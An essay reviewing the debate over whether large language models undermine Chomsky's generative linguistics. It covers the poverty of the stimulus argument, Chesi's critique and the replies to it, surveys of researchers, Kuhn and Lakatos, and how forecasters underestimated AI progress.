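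Any model that learned from only as much language as a child receives would need suitable biases, and Kodner and colleagues ask what those would be "if not some form of the Universal Grammar". Piantadosi has the stronger position here, because Universal Grammar means constraints specific to language. If any helpful bias counted as Universal Grammar, the hypothesis could not be false.

The amount of training data is a stronger objection. Piantadosi admits that the models read at least a few thousand times as much as a child hears. He guesses that most of the excess teaches them about meaning and the world rather than syntax, and he predicted that small changes in design would make learning from little data possible. Kodner and colleagues doubted that the field would put much effort into this, since engineers had always improved their systems by adding text. The BabyLM competition shows that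 they underestimated the interest. But Yang and colleagues' tests of small transformers on the classic case of question formation do not support Piantadosi's prediction.

Piantadosi also sees an irony in the critics' position. They used to say that learning was impossible, and now they say both that the models learn too well, since they can learn impossible languages, and that they need too much data. The two current complaints are compatible, because a learner with weak biases would need more evidence to settle on English and, with enough evidence, could also settle on a language no human speaks. Piantadosi is right, though, that critics asserted the point about impossible languages before anyone had measured how much data a model needs to learn possible and impossible ones.

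### Probability, memory and meaning

Piantadosi also thinks that human grammar probably resembles language models in computing with probabilities, having no separate component for syntax, and memorising a great many phrases. In reply to Chomsky, who had called the probability of a sentence useless, he points out that probability measures simplicity, which Minimalists care about. An ideal code needs −log₂ P bits for a sentence of probability P, so a sentence with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten bits. The model that gives a text the highest probability therefore also gives it the shortest description.

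Katzir objected that a model's probabilities do not separate grammaticality from likelihood, and he and Danny Fox repeated the objection in 2024. A generative grammar would exclude "Snails died the old" and leave word rarity to other parts of the theory, while a model's single probability reflects both. The objection answers Piantadosi's claim because he presents the model as a theory of grammar, and a list of probabilities does not show which strings are grammatical. But as Hu and colleagues showed in their reply to Leivada, this does not mean that the model lacks knowledge of grammaticality.

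Portelance and Jasbi (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics*, answer Katzir by distinguishing the probability of a string from the probability of the structures that could have produced it. They argue that a network's internal states may encode these structures even though its output does not reveal them. They admit that nobody has a general method for getting a grammar out of a transformer. They go too far when they say that a language model's string probabilities have the same flaws as an n-gram model's, since a transformer uses far more context.

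The models' success is weak evidence that grammar itself is a matter of degree. Training needs continuous numbers, but the result can still be all-or-nothing, as when the parameter α settles at 0. Piantadosi himself says that the best route to a discrete grammar might go through continuous representations. That supports gradual learning, which many generative linguists could accept.

His case for memory is stronger. Miller and Chomsky argued that a child could not learn a billion parameters. Piantadosi points out that a brain has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, too many to set one at a time during childhood or to specify in the three billion letters of the human genome. Brains get wired anyway, so Miller and Chomsky's argument must be flawed. This removes an old reason for thinking that grammar must be small, though it does not show how large grammar is.

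The two sides draw opposite conclusions about syntax and meaning from the same facts. Piantadosi asked ChatGPT for ten more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and got sentences such as "Purple fluffy clouds dream wildly". He takes this to show that a system which mixes syntax with meaning can still generalise about syntax. Ramchand replies that most semanticists understand meaning as a relation between words and the world, and that a model trained only on text has no access to it. If the model learns grammar anyway, then syntax does not depend on meaning in that sense, which is close to what Chomsky has always held. She also notes that Piantadosi separates syntax from meaning when he says that syntax takes much less data to learn. Her argument works for models trained on text alone, but it leaves open whether children, who do have access to the world, learn syntax without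 using that access.

### Chesi's concessions

Some of Piantadosi's criticism found support within generative linguistics. Cristiano Chesi works in Pavia on computer implementations of Minimalist grammar. In *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (2025), he calls Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky ruthless and says generative linguists deserve it. He recalls a 2013 meeting where leading syntacticians tried to list their field's open problems, as David Hilbert had done for mathematics in 1900. Nearly every problem came with a proposed solution, but the assumptions behind one solution often contradicted those behind another.

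Chesi concedes less about the poverty of the stimulus than his abstract suggests. He gives up the classic example, turning statements into questions, because ChatGPT could already do this correctly in May 2023. He also thinks generative linguists are wrong to fall back on the complaint that models need too much text. He would rather show that a model misses a distinction that speakers make, however much text it was trained on. English speakers accept "Who did you see a painting of?" and reject "Who did you see a painting that was representing exactly?". He thinks failures on a handful of such sentences would outweigh success on thousands of ordinary ones.

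He concludes that current models do not challenge the strong version of the argument, which says that no amount of ordinary language would be enough. His evidence does not support this well, because much of it comes from BabyLM, which tests learning from small amounts of text, and the strong version is about any amount. The 2023 BabyLM winner, by his rough count, went through 100 million words 450 times and still did poorly on some tests. GPT-5.4's scores on the benchmark by Yang and colleagues count against the strong version.

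He also suggests that if networks learned most of the disputed contrasts from plausible amounts of text, this would support the poverty of the stimulus argument by showing that the networks' design makes language learnable. Since he takes the models' failures as support too, the experiment cannot test the argument. Kodner and colleagues' broad use of "Universal Grammar" has the same weakness.

Chesi concedes more on simplicity. Minimalists say that Merge, which joins two expressions into one, is the simplest possible operation. Piantadosi asked what it is simpler than, since many other elementary systems can also build hierarchical structures, and complained that Berwick and Chomsky never compare them. Chesi agrees that the notion of simplicity needs work. Merge can build "Alice scolds Bill" by joining "scolds" to "Bill" and then adding "Alice". It can equally join "Alice" to "Bill" and then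 add "scolds", which makes "Alice Bill" a phrase. The theory needs a constraint to rule this out, and any measure of its simplicity has to include that constraint.

In 1997 Edward Stabler showed how to do this formally. In his version each word carries features, so "scolds" requires a noun phrase and "Bill" supplies one, and Merge applies only when the features match. Chesi complains that most generative linguists ignored this work. He also objects that Merge builds sentences backwards. A listener hears "Alice" first, but Merge starts with "scolds" and "Bill", so a listener using the grammar would have to undo its steps. He proposes that each new word should join the structure built so far, and says this resembles how Elman's network processes a sentence.

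Chesi proposes measuring a theory's simplicity by the length of the instructions it needs to cover the data. His own Minimalist grammar of English, including its vocabulary, takes up 177 kilobytes, while GPT-3 needs about 350 gigabytes, two million times as much. He admits that the comparison won't be fair until both have to account for the same facts, because existing Minimalist grammars cover far fewer. He would exclude from that comparison any facts that make a theory longer without helping it explain anything else.

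He asks generative linguists for complete formal theories and for a shared set of test sentences, including ungrammatical ones. SyntaxGym, an online collection of 39 test suites with about 4,000 sentences, already provides such tests for language models. A variant of GPT-2 got nearly 90 per cent of the sentences right. Piantadosi had complained that supporters of Minimalist grammars had not entered it.

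### Replies to Chesi

The *Italian Journal of Linguistics*, which published Chesi's article, printed several replies with it, including one by Hao about the sociology of the field. Ginsburg, who also writes programs that implement Minimalist theories, looked at where SyntaxGym came from. Its designers chose 16 of the 47 phenomena summarised in Carnie's textbook, which Piantadosi had also studied. Generative linguists have accounts of all the constructions he lists from it, but no single theory that covers them all.

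He doubts that anyone could write one that most Minimalists would accept. For a program he described in 2024, he had to decide whether a verb moves to its position within the syntax or after it, and whether one part of a clause inherits features from another. Linguists disagree about both. He attributes the disagreement to how little anyone understands about language, and he would like software that lets theorists test their ideas without programming. The disagreement explains why Minimalists have no entry in the contest, but it also confirms Chesi's complaint.

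Ramchand agrees that generative grammar has to improve, but thinks formalisation would not be enough. Even a fully explicit theory would predict only which sentences are grammatical, so it would be no use to a psychologist who measures reading times or brain activity. She wants linguists to work out how the mind uses a grammar, with neural networks among their tools. She also thinks the models are not evidence for or against the poverty of the stimulus, because children learn from far less language, in a different way, and in order to understand and communicate with other people. This objection holds for the largest models, but it is too sweeping, because researchers have since designed experiments with small models to reduce some of these differences.

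She worries most about a change in what counts as success. Chomsky had turned linguists' attention from recorded behaviour to the knowledge behind it. She thinks that accepting a model as the theory because it reproduces recorded behaviour would be a return to crude behaviourism.

Onea and colleagues think Chesi criticises one part of Minimalism and wrongly extends the verdict to the whole field. Many generative linguists compare languages and look for patterns of the form "if a language has property A, it also has property B". Onea and colleagues quote David Pesetsky on one such pattern, the "that-trace effect". English speakers say "Who do you think left?" but not "Who do you think that left?". Pesetsky argues that because languages across the world generally behave this way, speakers are unlikely to have learned it from the sentences they heard. A model trained on English could at best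 learn the English restriction. Since most languages will never have enough written text to train a large model, Onea and colleagues do not see how models could discover such patterns on their own.

Chesi's article underrates this achievement, which still does not show where the patterns come from. Piantadosi thinks that pressures of communication and memory could produce them, and he and Edward Gibson have calculated that establishing a true universal would take data from about 500 unrelated languages, probably more than exist. Onea and colleagues also leave Chesi's request for a common test largely unanswered. They say that no science of complex phenomena has a single formalism, which is fair, but linguists can still test theories in different formalisms on the same sentences.

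### Models as support for Chomsky's aims

Some linguists think the models help Chomsky's case. Ramchand notes that the models were trained only to predict words and came to represent word classes and hierarchical structure because this improved their predictions. She takes this as a sign that Chomsky was right and that general statistics between words are not enough. Her observation fits what researchers have found inside the models. It supports Chomsky's claim that sentences have hidden structure, but counts against the claim that this structure must be inborn.

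Portelance and Jasbi go further and argue that language models reinforce the basic principles of generative linguistics. In the 1950s Chomsky defined a grammar as a device that generates all the sentences of a language and no others, and they say a language model is such a device. They judge it with what they call the cognitive duck test, after an eighteenth-century mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest. A machine that looks and behaves like a duck fits the observations, but it also needs a duck's insides to be a good description, and has to develop as ducks do to be an explanation. They rate language models well on behaviour and poorly on development. Ginsburg objects that Chomsky also required a grammar to assign structures to sentences, and he sees no clear evidence that the models do.

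Portelance and Jasbi also connect the models with a goal that Chomsky had set aside. In *Syntactic Structures* he distinguished a procedure that discovers a grammar from data from one that only chooses between grammars linguists have proposed. He thought discovery would require ever more complicated steps, and generative linguists have mostly worked on choosing. Portelance and Jasbi think neural networks now make discovery possible. They put most hope in less familiar networks that learn explicit rules with probabilities, because a linguist can read the resulting grammar. This is a sensible research programme, but its goal is closer to that of Harris and the structuralists than to Chomsky's.

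Their most useful proposal is to use language models to study Universal Grammar. Chomsky has said that language in the individual comes from genes, from experience, and from general principles that are not specific to language. In the Minimalist Program he asks how little has to be attributed to genes. A language model starts with almost no knowledge of language, so whatever it learns from a realistic amount of text does not need a genetic explanation, and whatever it fails to learn is a candidate for one. A success shows that the data and some general learner are enough, but a failure may only mean that transformers are the wrong general learner.

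### Models as support for usage-based linguistics

Usage-based linguists can more obviously claim the models' success as support for their views. Piantadosi thinks language models belong to the tradition of linguists who stressed memorised constructions, among them Goldberg and Tomasello, and calls the models' success a clear victory for statistical theories of learning. Goldberg has also cited the models' progress in support of her approach.

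Ben Ambridge and Liam Blything made the boldest version of the argument in 2024. They considered why English speakers can say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball", but can say "The man laughed" and not "Someone laughed the man". An OpenAI model from 2022 predicted people's ratings of such sentences with a correlation of about 0.9, while linguists' theories, stated in words, either made no precise predictions or needed extra assumptions to do so. Ambridge and Blything concluded that the models are better than theoretical linguists at this part of theoretical linguistics, and that the models embody approaches based on input and constructions, though "only very loosely".

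The qualification matters because usage-based theories involve more than learning from examples. In Tomasello's account, children learn language partly by working out what other people intend, but a model trained on text has no interaction with speakers. If it acquires grammar without reading intentions, that is at least as awkward for his account as for Chomsky's. Usage-based linguists also have to explain how children learn from so little language, and the small models that fail on question formation are roughly the kind of general learner their theories call for.

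## What changed in linguistics as a discipline

A few dozen authors have written most of the published debate about language models and linguistic theory, and people who write replies usually have strong views. Their arguments do not show whether other linguists have changed their minds, or whether generative linguistics has lost students, jobs or funding. Chesi thinks the field is in trouble because it lacks rigour, though one reply to him gives a different cause.

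### Rigour or outside support

In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, Hao (2025) argues that generative linguists mostly explain language to one another, while language model researchers made their work useful to a wide range of people, who then wanted it to succeed. On this account, even a flawless theory of syntax would not save generative linguistics, because young researchers and funders would still see no reason to care about it.

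Hao notes that OpenAI was already publicising its models' writing in 2019, but Piantadosi did not declare generative linguistics refuted until 2023, when ChatGPT was a commercial success. The timing is weak evidence that commercial success prompted his claim, because the models also improved so much in those four years that a linguist could reasonably have been unimpressed by GPT-2 but astonished by ChatGPT.

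The history of funding is better evidence. In the 1960s, American defence money supported much of the early generative work at MIT, often through grants for machine translation. That money stopped when the government began to require that all military spending have a demonstrable military use. Hao also cites a 1975 report that the Ford Foundation refused to fund generative research because its practitioners had cut themselves off from the world outside linguistics. But generative linguistics stayed influential for decades after losing this support, so a lack of outside backers can't be enough to end its influence.

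Hao attributes the lack of rigour partly to the field's isolation. Readers feel they understand a simple explanation better, and a linguist can make an explanation simpler by leaving details vague and ignoring awkward data. A field that values the feeling of understanding above all else will therefore reward vagueness. Hao points out that the most thoroughly worked-out formal grammars are treebanks, collections of thousands of sentences with their structures marked. Computational linguists built them for language technology, and one even uses a Minimalist grammar. Chesi wants projects of this kind, but they are hard to justify if the only goal is to explain language to other theorists.

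Lexical Functional Grammar and Head-driven Phrase Structure Grammar are a useful test of both explanations. Both were rigorous enough to run as programs, but their alliance with computational linguists still lapsed, which counts against Chesi's explanation. Outsiders also had a stake in them but left when statistical methods served them better, which fits poorly with Hao's. Butt (2025), who works in Lexical Functional Grammar, accepts Chesi's recommendations for Minimalism but disagrees about what went wrong. Butt would combine rules and symbols with probabilities and matters of degree.

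Hao's argument rests on historical cases and includes no counts of students, jobs or grants, so it takes the decline for granted.

### What surveys can and can't tell us

Nobody seems to have surveyed theoretical linguists about what language models show. Such a survey would be feasible, since Lehecka and Östman have surveyed linguists about what everyone should know about language, and Brøcker (2017), in *Survey*, asked linguists of every theoretical school how far native speakers' intuitions count as evidence. Demiray (2026) announced the closest recent survey in August, in *Survey Participants Needed*. It is about what linguists contribute to building language technology, not what the technology implies for linguistics.

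Without such a survey, nobody can say whether Chesi is unusual in giving up the classic argument from question formation or whether most generative linguists had already quietly done so. It is also too late to measure the change directly. A survey now could ask linguists what they believed in 2020, but people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

Müller (2025) argues in *Large Language Models* that current models do not refute Chomsky's theories, because they differ from human brains in many ways. But his impression is that their practical success has made it more plausible, to linguists and laypeople alike, that Chomsky's claims about innateness are wrong. If he is right, opinion has changed more than the evidence has, roughly as Hao would expect.

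In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP). They asked respondents whether they agreed with a series of statements and what share of the community they thought would agree.

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
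| Representations of language structure based on linguistic theory will be necessary for some important problems | 50% | 12–19 points lower |
| Strong biases designed by experts, such as a universal grammar, will be necessary for some important problems | 51% | 12–19 points lower |
| One of the five most-cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% | 12–19 points lower |
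| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

The gap on scaling was the largest in the survey. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues believed in scale alone, but about one in six did. Michael and colleagues were surprised by the 61 per cent. They remarked that the most-cited systems of 2022 took little from cognitive science beyond rough ideas of neurons, attention and tokens, all well over 50 years old.

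The sample is small and lopsided. The 327 respondents were about 5 per cent of the researchers who qualified, 58 per cent of them worked in the United States, and many had heard of the survey through Twitter. Women were more likely than men to expect linguistic structure to be necessary (65 per cent against 42 per cent). The wording matters too, because someone who thinks linguistic theory will be needed for just one important problem should still agree with the second statement.

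Michael and colleagues ran the survey in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. It found that doubts about learning from text alone were common among engineers too, and about half of them still expected to need something like what linguists offer. That expectation now looks wrong. In 2025 the computational linguist Mark Johnson said that the models handled language well enough for most practical tasks without built-in linguistic structure.

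### Signs of engagement and division

In July 2025 the seminar at which Johnson spoke brought 40 invited scholars to Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany for a week. They came from computational linguistics, language technology and cognitive science, so their views don't show what theoretical linguists think. Christopher Potts thought the models had learned much of what syntactic theory describes, while Philip Resnik argued that they fail as models of the mind at every level of description. The level matters because two programs can compute the same function in different ways, one with a loop and the other by calling itself, and give identical answers. Resnik added that faith in language models resembles Chomsky's approach, since both look for one elegant solution to a problem that evolution solved messily. He still considered the models a game-changing tool for building theories of the mind.

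One of the seminar's working groups tried to agree on what linguistic theory is for. According to Rogers and colleagues, its members broadly agreed that the field should explain patterns of language and that theories should engage with how children develop. They also discussed a finding by Potts and two colleagues that a model handles questions and clefts with a shared mechanism. The group concluded that more findings like this would support the abstractions of linguistic theory, but would also show that a model can arrive at them without innate guidance.

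Another group, which included Potts and Kyle Mahowald, worked on impossible languages. Both had co-written the study that Hunter criticised for not comparing a counting rule with a structural one. The group accepted that a fairer comparison was needed and found a way to avoid having to decide where each object ends. English already has a suitable structural rule in sentences like "Pick the book on the table up", where "up" follows the whole object. A program could move "up" to a fixed distance from the verb, giving "Pick the book on the up table", and researchers could then compare how well models learn the two versions.

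The members disagreed about what makes a language impossible. They imagined identical twins separated at birth, one of whom grows up in a community whose language has counting rules. In the scenario, brain scans show that that twin processes speech with brain areas that scientists do not associate with language. Some members would conclude that the twin's language is not a natural language, and others would conclude that the neuroscience was wrong.

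In *Large Language Models for Linguistics*, Levshina and Katzir proposed a workshop for the 2026 meeting of the Societas Linguistica Europaea, a European linguistics society. Only one of its five questions was about the models' consequences for linguistic theory. The others concerned reliable and ethical use, how to talk about the models without treating them as people, how their text differs from human writing, and the shortage of data for most languages. Levshina and Katzir find it hard to deny that the models have learned some non-trivial syntax, but they leave open what follows for how people learn and process language.

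*Linguists don't agree about AI* (Deal 2026) describes another dispute that is not about linguistic theory, over whether researchers may use AI to write papers or recommendation letters, find references or make images for class. The journal *Language* asks authors who use AI tools to give the tool's name and version, the dates and a full description of what they did with it. Deal, a linguist at Berkeley, warns junior scholars that some linguists, including powerful ones, will think badly of anyone who publishes AI-generated text. Linguists need not divide over using AI the same way they divide over theory, since someone can reject Universal Grammar and also refuse to use a chatbot.

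Many linguists evidently use language models. *Initial indications of generative AI writing in linguistics research publications* examined 26,010 abstracts published in the top 100 linguistics journals between 2020 and 2024. Twelve words associated with AI writing became 28 per cent more frequent, but only in 2024. This is a measurable change in how linguists work, but it is not evidence of what they believe.

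### Kuhn's standard and Lakatos's

Whether linguistics has changed is a separate question from whether it has changed for good reasons. The historian Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered ways to answer them.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that scientists in an established field share a "paradigm", a set of model solutions that students learn and that determines which problems seem worth working on. They treat most failed predictions as puzzles to solve later. If the failures pile up, some researchers, often young or new to the field, take up a rival paradigm. No single experiment forces the others to follow, and the change is complete only when the community has converted or been replaced. Judging linguistics by this standard requires looking at what students now learn, whom departments hire and which problems journal editors consider important.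 The available evidence shows generative linguists adopting their opponents' methods, which falls far short of conversion. Lan, Chemla and Katzir, for example, train and test networks to defend the poverty of the stimulus argument.

Hao also borrows Kuhn's idea of incommensurability, in which rival communities use such different concepts and methods that neither can settle the dispute on terms the other accepts. Generative linguists ask whether a speaker judges a sentence to be ill-formed, while model researchers ask which of two sentences is more probable. A child who judges sentences must at some point abandon wrong rules, and may need evidence about errors to do so. A model that only ranks sentences never has to abandon a rule, because it can give a low probability to the sentences the rule produces. So evidence that matters a great deal to one side may not matter to the other.

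Hao overstates a real difference between the two sides. Hao argues that a language model has no reason to prefer "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" to the correct question, because only a learner that moves words around would make that mistake. The model's success would then be no evidence against Universal Grammar. Yet transformers trained on 100 million words barely beat chance on such questions, so success is not automatic and a model that achieves it has learned something. The two sides also argue over shared evidence. Lan and colleagues used networks' failures on sentences with gaps to challenge an argument that Wilcox and colleagues had based on networks' successes. Kuhn himself later said that scientists on both sides of a revolution can appeal to common values, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity.

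Kuhn's standard cannot distinguish a field that changed because of evidence from one that changed because of funding. In 1970 Lakatos proposed judging how a theory is revised. A research programme, he said, has a core that its supporters will not give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He considered such adjustments normal, and judged them by whether the adjusted theory predicts something new and whether some of those predictions come true. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune there. When Mercury strayed too, Urbain Le Verrier, who had predicted Neptune's position, proposed another hidden planet. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity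 later explained Mercury's orbit without one.

The claim that children could not learn grammar "from so little" is the revision most worth testing in this way. It predicts that models trained on as much language as a child hears will fail on the disputed constructions, but the theory did not predict that they would do badly on questions and much better on islands and reflexives. Critics of Universal Grammar also expected models to do worse with less text, so a poor score alone is weak evidence for the claim. Correctly predicting in advance which constructions these models would miss would be much stronger evidence.

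Counting any helpful bias as Universal Grammar does worse by Lakatos's standard, because it predicts nothing. The critics have to meet the standard too, and Piantadosi's prediction about learning from little data has not yet come true for question formation. Lakatos thought some failing programmes recover, and he set no deadline for abandoning them, so his test is better for judging revisions than for deciding when to abandon a programme.

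### How forecasters did

Many people besides linguists expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly.

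Todd, who was more optimistic than most, estimated in August 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted this kind of progress. Gary Marcus, who had joined Iris Berent in rejecting Pater's plan to reconcile linguists and neural network researchers, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

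The AI researchers in that survey had no stake in Universal Grammar, yet they also underestimated AI. Loyalty to Chomsky is therefore not needed to explain why linguists underestimated the models, though it may have made the error worse. Not every forecast underestimated AI. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far, and Todd's forecast of AI companies' revenue may turn out too high.

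Most forecasters were wrong about when something would happen, whereas Everaert and colleagues wrote that statistical tools "will not work" for parasitic gaps, without giving a date or saying what score would count as working. Because Todd's forecasts were numerical, he could see that they were wrong and look for the reason. He had placed them about halfway between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also read a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark as a small step, although under steady exponential growth it takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. He had corrected both errors by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.
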